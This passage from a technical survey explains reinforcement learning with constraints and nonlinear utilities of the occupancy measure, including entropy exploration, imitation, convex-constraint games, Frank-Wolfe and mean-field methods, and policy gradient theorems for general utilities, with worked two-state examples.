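Storing thousands of neural networks is impractical, and a policy drawn from them at random can still break the limit. Ding and colleagues prove that tightening the budget slightly during training removes the average violation, but an individual policy may still exceed the original budget. They argue in the last-iterate paper that a guarantee on the average is poor for safety-critical systems, where the policy in use at each moment has to be acceptable. Guarantees for the final policy came later, and research on them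 for linear constraints continues in papers such as *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

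## Nonlinear objectives and the loss of a fixed reward, 2019 to 2021

All the methods so far depend on a reward that stays the same while the policy changes. Around 2019, reinforcement learning researchers took up several goals that in general no fixed reward can express, including exploring an unfamiliar environment, copying an expert and keeping many measurements of behaviour inside a target region. Each of these goals is easy to write as a function of λ. The first methods replaced the nonlinear problem with a sequence of ordinary ones, each with its own fixed reward, and solved those with existing algorithms, so they needed no new gradient formula.

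### Three goals as functions of λ

Suppose an agent enters an environment before anyone has decided what it should do there. A sensible preparation is to learn to reach every part of the environment. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed to maximise the entropy of the agent's state shares,

f(λ) = −Σ λ(s) ln λ(s),

where the sum runs over states. Entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state, and it is largest when the agent divides its time evenly. Hazan and colleagues also considered the average of ln(1/λ(s)) over all states, which the agent should make as small as possible. This measure is harsher, because it becomes infinite if the agent never visits some state.

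Counting visits makes little sense when there are so many states that the agent rarely sees one twice. If each state-action pair comes with a list of numerical features φ(s,a), the agent can try to cover the feature space instead. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give the objective

f(λ) = smallest eigenvalue of Σ λ(s,a) φ(s,a) φ(s,a)ᵀ.

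For each direction in feature space, the average squared feature along that direction is linear in λ. The smallest eigenvalue is concave in λ because it is the minimum of these linear functions over all directions.

Imitation starts from an expert's occupancy measure λ_E, which the designer estimates from demonstrations. The agent should make its own measure as close to λ_E as possible, for example by maximising

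f(λ) = −‖λ − λ_E‖²,

the negative squared distance. The earlier goal of spending 30 per cent of the time in state A is a miniature of this problem. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, trace the formulation to work by Abbeel and Ng in 2004. They also show that GAIL, a popular imitation algorithm that trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, minimises a convex function of the occupancy measures. The skill-learning algorithm DIAYN maximises the same kind of function so that its policies visit different states. Maximising a convex function is not a convex problem, so DIAYN falls outside the framework although its formula is nearly identical.

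The last goal concerns safety. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, replace the reward with a vector of measurements z(s,a), such as the distance covered or a 1 whenever the agent hits a rock. The expected discounted total of these measurements is

z̄(λ) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ λ(s,a) z(s,a),

and the designer requires it to lie in a convex set C. As an objective, this becomes

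f(λ) = −dist(z̄(λ), C),

the negative distance from the totals to the set. It is zero exactly when the requirement holds. A linear CMDP is the case in which C sets a separate limit on each measurement. A general convex set can tie the measurements together. If there is one measurement for each cell of a grid, C can be a ball around the uniform distribution, which forces the agent to spread its visits.

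The same goals can serve as constraints, which leaves the objective free for something else. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) expresses imitation as the constraint that λ stay within a distance ε of an expert's measure. It also covers a cost known only to lie in a given set. The agent must then stay within budget for the worst cost in that set, and this worst case is convex in λ because it is a maximum of linear functions.

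*Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which a utility switches electric water heaters on and off so that their average consumption follows a target profile. The loss is typically quadratic in the distribution of the heaters over temperatures and on-off states. Whether one heater should be on depends on how many others are.

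### Why no fixed reward works

In the two-state example, under a fixed reward, either one of the two deterministic policies is optimal or all policies are equally good, as with the reward r − μc for different values of μ. Entropy is largest at d = 0.5, where p = 8/9, and no fixed reward makes that policy the only optimal one.

Zahavy and colleagues prove the general result that, for some environments and convex costs, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as the cost. Their proof uses the fact that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while a concave objective such as entropy can have its maximum away from the corners of Λ, at a point that only a randomized policy can reach. An algorithm that always ends with the best-looking action in each state cannot find such a maximum.

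A linear constraint can also force an optimal policy to randomise, as the budget example showed, but an entropy objective does so without a constraint, because extra time in A adds less to the objective the more time the policy already spends there.

The Bellman recursion fails for the same reason. One could try to define the value of a state as the entropy that a policy achieves when it starts there. From B the agent never leaves, so V(B) = 0 and B's reward must be zero. For A, the recursion would read

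V(A) = r(A) + 0.9 · p · V(A), so r(A) = (1 − 0.9p) · V(A).

No single value of r(A) satisfies the recursion for all three policies. The entropy is 0.325 at p = 0, 0.693 at p = 8/9, and zero at p = 1, which requires r(A) to be 0.325, 0.139, and zero, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues point out that without additive rewards, the Bellman equation does not hold, and dynamic programming and methods that learn values from experience, such as Q-learning, no longer work. Even the action value Q(s,a) has no clear meaning. Under an entropy objective, the value of going to B depends on how much time the policy spends in B on all its other runs, which cannot be determined from the current state.

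Some of the additive theory still holds, including the argument that the agent can ignore the past. Hazan and colleagues recall that for any policy, even a history-dependent one, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure. Since f depends only on λ, the two policies score the same. The linear programs of the 1960s also have direct successors. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* notes that existing solvers can handle some of the nonlinear constraints, so in a small, known environment, constraining the occupancy measure to a ball around an expert's poses no special difficulty.

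As in the additive problem, an objective that is concave in the occupancy measure can be non-concave in the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this for the entropy of the state shares with a six-state environment. The entropy is also non-concave in the two-state example. The policy p = 4/9, halfway between p = 0 and p = 8/9, has an entropy of 0.451, which is below the 0.509 average for the two end policies.

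### Best responses and where they lead

If no reward stays correct for every policy, one can at least find a reward that is correct for small changes to the current one. This is the local reward of the 30 per cent example, the gradient of f at the current λ, and its usual name is the pseudo-reward. For entropy, the pseudo-reward of state s is

−ln λ(s) − 1,

which is high for rarely visited states and low for common ones. The obvious plan is to compute it, hold it fixed, and let an ordinary algorithm find the optimal policy for it. That policy is the best response to the current one. The table applies the plan to the example.

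| p | Share of time in A | Entropy | Pseudo-reward in A | Pseudo-reward in B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.303 | −0.895 | always stay (p = 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.474 | 0.705 | −0.799 | always stay (p = 1) |
| 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.307 | −0.307 | any policy |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | infinite | go at once (p = 0) |

At p = 0 the agent spends nine times as long in B as in A, so the pseudo-reward is higher in A by ln 9, about 2.2. The best response is to stay in A forever, which is the worst possible policy because its entropy is zero. Under that policy the pseudo-reward in B is infinite, so the best response is to leave A immediately. An agent that always switched to the best response would alternate between these two deterministic policies and never come near p = 8/9.

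The pseudo-reward is accurate only close to the current policy. At p = 0, the predicted gain in entropy from moving to p = 1 is 0.9 × 2.2, or about 1.98, but no policy can have an entropy above 0.693. A small step towards staying does raise the entropy, so the error comes from the size of the move.

At the optimum, the pseudo-reward is the same in both states, so every policy is a best response and solving the ordinary problem gives no information about which to choose. Such ties are typical when the optimal policy must randomise. If λ* is optimal, it maximises the total pseudo-reward over Λ, with the pseudo-reward computed at λ*. When λ* is a mixture of several corners, those corners must therefore all tie for the maximum. The linear Lagrangian had the same property at μ = 1, where every policy scored 5.

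### Partial steps through mixtures

Hazan and colleagues keep the best response but move only part of the way towards it. Their method is the conditional gradient method, which Frank and Wolfe introduced for quadratic programming in 1956. It maintains a mixture of policies as a list with a weight for each. As in the budget example, the agent draws one policy at the start of each run, so changing the weights moves the occupancy measure in a straight line through Λ. Each round has four steps:

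1. Estimate the state shares of the current mixture from sample runs.
2. Compute the pseudo-reward at those shares.
3. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a near-optimal policy for that reward.
4. Add the new policy to the list with weight η, and multiply all the old weights by 1 − η.

In the example with η = 0.1, the mixture starts at the policy that goes at once, which spends a share d = 0.1 of its time in A. The best response is to stay, with d = 1, so the mixture moves to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Over the next five rounds, d rises to 0.271, 0.344, 0.410, 0.469 and 0.522. A now has the larger share, so the pseudo-reward is higher in B and the next best response is to go. From then on, d stays between 0.46 and 0.55, and the mixture's entropy stays within 0.005 of the maximum.

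The proof of convergence uses concavity. The linear approximation of a concave function never underestimates the gain from moving to another point, so the predicted gain from moving to λ* is at least the current shortfall. The best response has a predicted gain at least as large as that of λ*. A step of size η therefore recovers at least a fraction η of the shortfall, minus a penalty for curvature:

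next shortfall ≤ (1 − η) · current shortfall + βη².

Here β limits how fast the pseudo-reward can change as λ changes. The shortfall shrinks to about βη, plus small terms from errors in steps 1 and 3. With η proportional to ε/β, getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of (β/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds. This number does not depend directly on the number of states.

Entropy itself does not qualify, because its pseudo-reward grows without limit as a state's share goes to zero, so no finite β exists. Hazan and colleagues replace ln λ(s) with ln(λ(s) + σ) for a small σ. This changes the entropy by at most σ times the number of states, but β becomes 2/σ. Keeping the change small with more states requires a smaller σ, so the bound again depends on the number of states. For two states and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 340,000 rounds, while the run above needed three, so worst-case figures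 of this kind are a poor guide to practice.

In an unknown environment, the agent must also learn what its actions do. For a fixed β, the number of runs that Hazan and colleagues' algorithm needs grows as 1/ε³. For entropy, the smoothing again increases the growth, to 1/ε⁶.

Hazan and colleagues tried the method on three simulated control tasks. They used REINFORCE for step 3 in the two small tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a pendulum. For the third, a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state, they used a more recent algorithm and estimated the visits on a coarse grid over seven dimensions. In all three tasks the entropy rose from round to round, and the robot reached more distinct positions in the same time as the mixture grew. They compared the method only with an agent that acted at random, so the experiments show that the method runs with neural networks but not how it compares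 with other ways of exploring.

### Constraints as a game

Miryoosefi and colleagues reached a similar scheme from game theory. They want to bring the measurement totals z̄ into the set C, and they begin by writing the distance to C as a maximum. For example, if there is one measurement x, which must not be positive, its distance to the allowed region is max(0, x), which is the largest value of w · x for w between 0 and 1. The same identity holds when C is a cone (a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points), with w now a vector of length at most 1 chosen from the directions that point away from C.

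The distance is now the outcome of a game between two players. The first chooses a weight vector w to make w · z̄ large, and the second chooses a policy to make it small. For a given w, the second player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −w · z(s,a). After each round, the first player shifts w in the direction of the latest totals, which increases the weight on the measurements that are furthest out of bounds. The method, ApproPO, returns an equal mixture of all the policies found.

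After T rounds, the distance from the mixture's totals to C exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1−γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where B is the largest possible length of a measurement vector, ε₀ is the error of the reinforcement learning algorithm and ε₁ is the error in the estimated totals. More rounds shrink only the first term, so a poor learner leaves a permanent error. With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and no errors, the bound needs a million rounds for a distance of 0.1. For convex sets that are not cones, Miryoosefi and colleagues add an artificial constant measurement, which makes the set a slice of a cone in a space with one more dimension.

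In a test of ApproPO, a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal on a small grid without hitting rocks. The discounted probability of a crash had to stay below 0.2 and the return above −0.17. ApproPO met both limits after about 8,000 steps in the environment, roughly as many as RCPO, an earlier primal-dual method for linear constraints. ApproPO also satisfied an added limit of 0.12 on the distance between the rover's visits and a uniform spread over half of the grid, a constraint that RCPO cannot express. This constraint raised the number of dual variables from 2 to 66, still far fewer than the 8,704 weights of the policy network.

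ApproPO finds a policy that satisfies a set of constraints but does not maximise a reward directly. To maximise a reward, the user adds a minimum return as another constraint and searches for the highest minimum that the method can still satisfy.

### The Fenchel conjugate and the cost player

Zahavy and colleagues extended the game from distances to any convex function. Write h(λ) = −f(λ) for the cost to minimise. The tool is the Fenchel conjugate of h,

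h*(w) = max over y of (w · y − h(y)).

For a convex h (with a mild continuity condition), applying the operation twice gives back the original function:

h(λ) = max over w of (w · λ − h*(w)).

Each w gives a linear function of λ that lies on or below h everywhere, and the conjugate h*(w) sets its height so that it just touches h. The curved function h is the maximum of these linear functions.

The goal of spending 30 per cent of the time in A has the cost h(d) = (d − 0.3)². Its conjugate is 0.3w + w²/4, which gives

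(d − 0.3)² = max over w of ( w(d − 0.3) − w²/4 ).

At d = 0.5 the best w is 0.4, and the right side is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, which equals the squared distance. In general the best w is 2(d − 0.3), the gradient of the cost at the current d, and −w is the pseudo-reward.

The convex problem becomes a game in which a policy player chooses λ to minimise w · λ − h*(w) and a cost player chooses w to maximise it. For a fixed w, the policy player solves an ordinary problem with the reward −w. Because the expression is linear in λ and concave in w, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, and it has an equilibrium. As in the linear Lagrangian, knowing the equilibrium w is not enough to find the policy. In the 30 per cent example, the equilibrium is at w = 0, which makes every policy equally good for the policy player. Zahavy and colleagues therefore run the game repeatedly and average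 the policy player's occupancy measures.

Their guarantee bounds the error in terms of each player's average regret, which is how much worse the player's choices did on average than the best single choice in hindsight. If after K rounds the policy player's average regret is at most a and the cost player's is at most b, the averaged λ has a cost within a + b of the optimum. Standard learning algorithms have average regret of order 1/√K, so the error shrinks at that rate. The players do not need to converge, and the theorem covers any pair of algorithms with low regret.

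Many known methods are special cases of this game. If the cost player always uses the gradient at the average of all past measures and the policy player always gives the best response, the game is exactly the conditional gradient method, which is the scheme of Hazan and colleagues. The projection algorithm of Abbeel and Ng for imitation is the same method with the squared distance as the objective. Primal-dual methods for linear CMDPs also fit, with the cost player also choosing the multiplier. Zahavy and colleagues sketch an extension to convex constraints but do not analyse its regret.

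The policy player does not have to solve each problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues prove that UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by acting on optimistic estimates, still has low regret when a known reward changes from round to round. With UCRL2 as the policy player, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with at least 1/ε³ when the agent solves every problem to sufficient accuracy before moving on. Both counts assume that the cost player knows the agent's true occupancy measure. In practice the agent has to estimate it, and Zahavy and colleagues only conjecture that 1/ε² remains possible.

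The title "Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs" is thus true of a sequence of rewards that responds to the agent's behaviour, but not of a fixed reward.

### A crowd in place of an agent

Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) interpret the changing reward differently in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in June 2021. They imagine a very large population of identical agents that all follow the same policy, so λ is the population's distribution over state-action pairs. Each agent's reward is the gradient of f at λ. If f is the entropy, an agent in state s receives a reward of −ln λ(s) − 1, which is lower where the population is denser. Economists and mathematicians call such a model a mean-field game.

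A policy is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent can gain by deviating from it while the rest of the crowd follows it. Geist and colleagues prove that for concave f the equilibria are exactly the maximisers of f. In the two-state example, when the crowd spends 90 per cent of its time in B, a lone agent does better in A. If every agent moves to A at once, that advantage disappears, so the best response fails because the agents do not coordinate. At p = 8/9 the two states give equal reward.

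A useful measure of progress in the game is a policy's exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating. It is 1.98 at p = 0 and zero at p = 8/9. Because f is concave, the shortfall in f is never larger than the exploitability. At p = 0 the shortfall is 0.368. An experimenter usually does not know the best achievable entropy, and so cannot compute the shortfall. Computing the exploitability requires only one best response, but finding that response means solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

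Geist and colleagues also identify the scheme of Hazan and colleagues as fictitious play, an old procedure in which each player responds to the average of all past play. With equal weights in the example, the average share of time in A after each of the first eight policies is 0.1, 0.55, 0.4, 0.55, 0.46, 0.55, 0.486 and 0.55, and after the ninth it is exactly 0.5. The list then contains four copies of "always stay" and five of "go at once", the same weights as in the budget problem. The link to the conditional gradient method gave a convergence rate for fictitious play in these games. With suitable weights, the shortfall shrinks as 1/T and the exploitability as 1/√T, provided the pseudo-reward does not change too abruptly. Entropy therefore needs smoothing here too.

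Algorithms from mean-field games can then be used for concave objectives. Geist and colleagues tested one of them, online mirror descent. In each round it computes the action values of the current policy under that policy's own pseudo-reward, adds them to a running total, and sets the next policy to the softmax of the total. This is the same kind of exponential step that the natural gradient takes in the additive problem, and it does not require solving a full problem in each round. At p = 8/9 in the example, staying and going have the same value, so the update leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a best-response method could not determine from the tie which policy to choose.

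On a grid of four connected rooms with known rules, mirror descent was much faster than fictitious play on all four test problems: entropy, matching a target distribution, a penalised cost and several rewards at once. The two methods used about the same number of policy evaluations. Geist and colleagues did not prove a convergence rate for mirror descent, and the convergence proof at the time covered only a continuous-time version. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* later proved an error of order 1/√K after K rounds for a related method with a simple closed-form update.

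The changing reward also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a fixed reward that explains an agent's behaviour. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) shows that the standard method does not apply if the agent was maximising a concave function of λ, and uses the equivalence with mean-field games to describe which rewards fit the behaviour.

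### Why a mixture is an awkward result

Hazan et al., Miryoosefi et al., and Zahavy et al. all prove their main guarantees for a mixture or an average of policies. In the example, the mixture with weights 4/9 and 5/9 has the largest possible entropy, but in any one run the agent either never leaves A or leaves it immediately. The single policy p = 8/9 has the same occupancy measure, but stays in A for nine steps on average before leaving. A user who wants the agent to explore within each run would prefer the single policy, but f has the same value for both because it depends only on the average over all runs.

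Hazan and colleagues point out that the runs of a mixture may not match those of any policy that depends only on the current state, because past actions reveal which policy the agent drew. In the example, an agent that has stayed once will certainly stay again.

The policies in the list can also be poor individually. Here they have entropies of 0 and 0.325, and only their combination reaches 0.693, so the user must keep all of them rather than just the last or the best one.

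Replacing the mixture with one policy is possible in principle. Geist and colleagues apply the recovery rule to the averaged occupancy measure, which gives

π(a|s) = Σ αᵢ λᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σ αᵢ λᵢ(s),

where αᵢ is the weight of policy πᵢ, λᵢ(s) is its share of time in s, and the sums run over the list. Each policy's action probabilities count in proportion to how often that policy visits the state. In the example, the formula for staying in A gives (4/9 × 1)/(4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 0.1) = 8/9, as it should.

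The formula is easy to apply to a small table of states. In a large environment, it requires estimating the share of time that every stored policy spends in every state the agent meets, which is hard. Methods that adjust the parameters of one policy avoid storing a list of policies, but they need the gradient of f(λ(θ)), which is computed mainly from the pseudo-reward.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* still states its guarantee for a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training. Its bound is stronger than the one for the conditional gradient method because it limits the average shortfall of the individual policies. By concavity, their mixture does at least as well as that average. In the example, the nine policies of fictitious play have an average entropy of only 0.18, so a bound of this kind would rule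 them out.

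## Two formulas for the gradient of a nonlinear objective, 2020 to 2025

The chain rule gives the gradient of f(λ(θ)) with respect to θ as a sum over state-action pairs:

∇f(λ(θ)) = Σ r(s,a) ∇λ(s,a), with r(s,a) = ∂f/∂λ(s,a).

Here r is the pseudo-reward at the current policy, and ∇λ(s,a) measures how the share of time spent in (s,a) changes with each parameter. Zhang and colleagues gave this formula in 2020 and noted that neither factor is easy to estimate. The pseudo-reward depends on λ, a distribution whose estimates converge very slowly when the state-action space is large. The other factor is the Jacobian J, a table with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every parameter. For the navigation task with 200,000 pairs, a network with 5,000 weights would give J a billion entries.

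Researchers have answered this objection with two formulas. One avoids both factors by solving a small optimisation problem. The other keeps the pseudo-reward and uses the ordinary policy gradient theorem to avoid computing J.

### The variational policy gradient theorem

Zhang and colleagues started from the Fenchel conjugate. Their f is concave, so the conjugate uses a minimum where the earlier one for convex costs used a maximum:

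f*(z) = min over y of (z·y − f(y)), and f(λ) = min over z of (z·λ − f*(z)).

The vector z has one entry for each state-action pair, so it can serve as a reward. Let v(z) = z·λ, which is 1−γ times the return under the reward z. For a fixed z, this objective is additive, so an agent can estimate v(z) by adding up z along its runs and estimate the gradient ∇v(z) with REINFORCE.

Now suppose that θ moves by a small step δx, where x is a direction and δ a small positive number. To first order, λ changes by δJx. Since z·(Jx) equals x·∇v(z), the conjugate formula gives the objective at the shifted measure without any mention of J:

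f(λ + δJx) = min over z of [ v(z) + δ x·∇v(z) − f*(z) ].

The next step is to charge a price of (δ/2)‖x‖² for the move and choose the best x. The result is the variational policy gradient theorem:

The gradient ∇f(λ(θ)) is the limit, as δ → 0, of the x that solves

max over x, min over z of [ v(z) + δ x·∇v(z) − f*(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖² ].

To see why the maximiser is the gradient, call the gradient G. A small step δx raises f by about δ x·G and costs (δ/2)‖x‖². The difference, δ(x·G − ½‖x‖²), is largest at x = G. For a finite δ there is a small error, because the pseudo-reward changes along the step. Setting the derivative in x to zero gives

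x = Jᵀr′, where r′ is the pseudo-reward at λ + δJx.

As δ shrinks to 0, the shifted measure approaches λ, r′ approaches r, and x approaches Jᵀr, the gradient given by the chain rule. The limit is necessary because at δ = 0 the direction x drops out of the expression, so every x is a maximiser. Zhang and colleagues also had to show that x and z stay bounded as δ shrinks, so that the shifted measure stays in the region where f is differentiable.

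For the entropy objective in the two-state example, with p as the parameter and p = 0.5, the maximiser is 0.296 when δ = 1, 0.423 when δ = 0.1 and 0.445 when δ = 0.01. These values approach the true slope, 0.4475.

### What the estimator does and how accurate it is

To use the theorem, the agent collects n runs of K steps with the current policy and replaces v(z) and ∇v(z) with averages over those runs. Zhang and colleagues then solve the max-min problem by alternating small updates of z and x. For the entropy of the state shares, the z updates have a simple reading. Each time a state s comes up in the data, its z(s) falls by a small amount α. At the same time every z(s) rises by α · exp(−z(s) − 1). The two movements balance when

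λ(s) = exp(−z(s) − 1), which means z(s) = −ln λ(s) − 1.

So z settles at the pseudo-reward. Each update of x moves it a little towards an ordinary policy gradient sample computed with z as the reward. The estimator is in effect a policy gradient method that learns its own reward from visits. Its memory use still grows with the size of the problem, since z has as many entries as λ and, for entropy, carries the same information.

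The 2020 error bound is for the unnormalised λ. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is at most of order

κ²(ℓ² + L²m²) / (n(1−γ)⁴) + κ²L² / (n(1−γ)⁶) + γᴷ.

The constant κ limits how strongly θ can move the action probabilities, ℓ is the largest possible pseudo-reward, L limits how fast the pseudo-reward changes with λ, and m limits how fast f* changes with z. The error shrinks as 1/√n, the usual rate for an average over runs. The last term comes from stopping the runs after K steps and is about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and K = 100. The number of state-action pairs does not appear directly, although the constants can depend on it.

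For a linear objective, L and m are zero, which leaves κ²ℓ²/(n(1−γ)⁴). A nonlinear objective therefore seems to introduce an extra factor of 1/(1−γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. This is partly because the entries of the unnormalised measure sum to 1/(1−γ), so a given rate of change L covers a much larger range of measures. Rewriting the constants for the normalised λ makes every term in n of order 1/(n(1−γ)²), and nonlinearity then has an effect only through the constants L and m.

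The conditions are fairly strict. The function f must be defined for every vector, not only those in Λ. Its pseudo-rewards must be bounded and change at a bounded rate, and f* must not be too steep. Plain entropy does not meet these conditions and needs smoothing, as it did in the conditional gradient method. The analysis also assumes that the action values are known, though unbiased estimates are enough.

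Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 states in which an agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. For several objectives, as the number of runs grew, the estimated gradient came to point in almost exactly the same direction as the true one. They computed the "true" gradient directly from the chain rule, using REINFORCE for the Jacobian and extra runs for the pseudo-reward. They had set this method aside as hard to estimate, but it was feasible on 16 states. The experiment provides little evidence about large state spaces, where the difficulty was supposed to matter. In a second test, gradient ascent on the entropy produced a policy that covered the grid much better than random moves.

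### The ordinary theorem with a frozen reward

The next year brought a shorter route. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, observed that the agent never needs J by itself. It needs only the product Jᵀr, and the policy gradient theorem already computes such products. For any fixed reward r, the return is r·λ/(1−γ), so its gradient is Jᵀr/(1−γ). The theorem estimates this vector from runs without forming J. The agent therefore computes the pseudo-reward at its current λ, freezes it, and applies the theorem as if the pseudo-reward were an ordinary reward:

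∇f(λ(θ)) = Σ λ(s,a) Q_r(s,a) ∇log π(a|s), with r held fixed at ∂f/∂λ.

Q_r is the action value of the current policy under the reward r. The factor 1/(1−γ) in the original theorem does not appear here because f is a function of the normalised λ. Papers that use an unnormalised measure have the same formula, with their own λ and pseudo-reward.

In the example at p = 0.5, the entropy's pseudo-rewards are 0.705 in A and −0.799 in B. The agent never leaves B, so the value of B is −0.799/(1 − 0.9) = −7.99. The value of A is then −5.26. Staying has an action value of 0.705 − 0.9 × 5.26 = −4.03, and going has 0.705 − 0.9 × 7.99 = −6.49. Multiplying the gap between them, 2.461, by the share of time in A, 0.182, gives a slope of 0.4475 in p. The chain rule gives the same slope, since the entropy rises by ln(0.818/0.182) = 1.504 per unit of d, d rises by 0.2975 per unit of p, and 1.504 × 0.2975 = 0.4475.

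The gradient depends only on the difference between the pseudo-rewards, 1.504. Adding the same constant to every entry of r changes the return of every policy equally, because the entries of λ always sum to one. The gradient is therefore the same as for a reward of 1.504 in A and 0 in B, and the earlier sample estimates can be rescaled and reused. The run that stays twice and then goes gave an estimate of 1.81 for a reward of 1 in A. It now gives 0.1 × 1.504 × 1.81 = 0.27 for the slope in the softmax parameter. The true slope is 0.112.

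The frozen-reward formula was already implicit in the 2020 proof, in a line where the maximising x equals the gradient of the return under the minimising z. Letting δ go to zero in that line gives the formula. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 2021 version as the simpler policy gradient theorem, and most later work uses it. It also covers more objectives, because it needs only a differentiable f, while the variational theorem needs a concave f in order to recover f from its conjugate.

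*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), which later papers cite as the 2022 work of Kumar and co-workers, proves the same formula in a way that shows where the action values come from. The proof begins with the gradient of λ. Let N(s,a | s′,a′) be the expected discounted number of visits to (s,a), counted from the moment the agent takes action a′ in state s′. Then

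∇λ(s,a) = Σ λ(s′) N(s,a | s′,a′) ∇π(a′|s′),

with the sum over all pairs (s′,a′). Each term is the effect of changing one choice. The factor λ(s′) measures how often the choice comes up, ∇π(a′|s′) how much it changes, and N how many visits to (s,a) follow from it. In the example, staying leads to 2.64 discounted visits to A and going leads to 1, so the slope of d in p is 0.182 × 1.64 = 0.2975, as before.

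The gradient of f is the sum of r(s,a) ∇λ(s,a) over (s,a). The sum of N(s,a | s′,a′) r(s,a) over (s,a) is the discounted total of r from (s′,a′) onward, which is Q_r(s′,a′). Substituting Q_r for this sum gives the policy gradient theorem. The argument uses a Bellman recursion only for Q_r, where the reward is held fixed, because f has no such recursion.

The pseudo-reward must be frozen during differentiation, even though it depends on θ. A reward that depends on θ normally adds the term Σ λ(s,a) ∇r(s,a) to the gradient, but that term is absent here because the objective is f(λ), not the average pseudo-reward. For example, if the goal is to spend 30 per cent of the time in A, and d is the fraction of time spent there, then f = −(d − 0.3)² and the pseudo-reward in A is −2(d − 0.3). The average pseudo-reward is −2d(d − 0.3), which is largest at d = 0.15, so a program that differentiated through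 the pseudo-reward would end at half the target. With entropy as the objective, the mistake would go unnoticed, because the average pseudo-reward is then the entropy minus one and has the same gradient.

The table shows that some pseudo-rewards depend on all of λ, while others depend on only a few totals. In the last two rows, V_c is the expected discounted cost, b is the limit on that cost, and β > 0 is the strength of a penalty. Both rows omit a common factor of 1/(1−γ).

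| Objective | Pseudo-reward for (s,a) | Needed from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the state shares | −ln λ(s) − 1 | share of time in s |
| Imitation, −‖λ − λ_E‖² | −2(λ(s,a) − λ_E(s,a)) | share of time in (s,a) |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix | (φ(s,a)·u)² | u, the least covered direction |
| Return plus β ln(b − V_c) | r(s,a) − βc(s,a)/(b − V_c) | V_c |
| Return under an augmented Lagrangian | r(s,a) − max(0, μ + β(V_c − b)) · c(s,a) | V_c |

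In 2020, Zhang and colleagues derived the entry for the logarithmic penalty, which they used to keep a policy within a cost limit. The only unknown in that row is one number, which an agent can estimate as easily as a return. On Frozen Lake with added obstacles, stronger penalties lowered both the cost and the reward.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian, which makes the objective nonlinear in λ even for a linear CMDP. In the budget example, the ordinary Lagrangian at μ = 1 gives every policy the same score. With β = 0.1 added, the pseudo-reward in A is 0.32 at p = 0.5, zero at the correct policy, p = 8/9, and −0.4 for a policy with d = 0.9. This breaks the tie and pushes the policy towards the correct one from both sides. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* shows that this gradient takes no more computation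 to estimate than in the standard problem, so common algorithms like proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can update the policy.

The formula has also been applied to problems with no explicit utility. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst reward in a set of candidates, to discourage it from exploiting flaws in a proxy for the true reward. This worst-case reward changes with the policy and equals the gradient of the robust objective with respect to λ. It is therefore a pseudo-reward, and guarantees for general utilities apply after some changes.

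For entropy and imitation, the pseudo-reward still requires estimates of λ. Kumar and co-workers expected these to be no harder to obtain than action values, since the same runs can be used for both, but Barakat and colleagues consider estimating λ the more delicate task in large spaces. The formula in Kumar and co-workers' theorem requires action values for the current policy, but the accompanying algorithm updates them as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. In the example at p = 0.5, the resulting values would make the slope 5.5 times too large. In bigger problems, they could also change its direction.

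### What "the theorem no longer applies" means

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues wrote that the policy gradient theorem fails for general utilities: "this elegant result no longer holds." The 2021 paper repeats this claim in its introduction, then uses the theorem to derive the gradient. The claim and the derivation are both correct because they refer to different things.

The original theorem expresses the gradient of an objective through that objective's action values. Entropy has no action values because no fixed reward adds up to it, and in this sense the theorem fails. A local version still holds. At each θ, there is an ordinary reward whose return has the same gradient as f, apart from the factor 1−γ, and the agent must recompute this reward after every update. The next table shows what happens in the example if the agent keeps using the pseudo-rewards from p = 0.5.

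| p | True slope of the entropy | Slope with the rewards from p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.4475 | 0.4475 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 3.38 |
| 0.95 | −3.42 | 6.44 |

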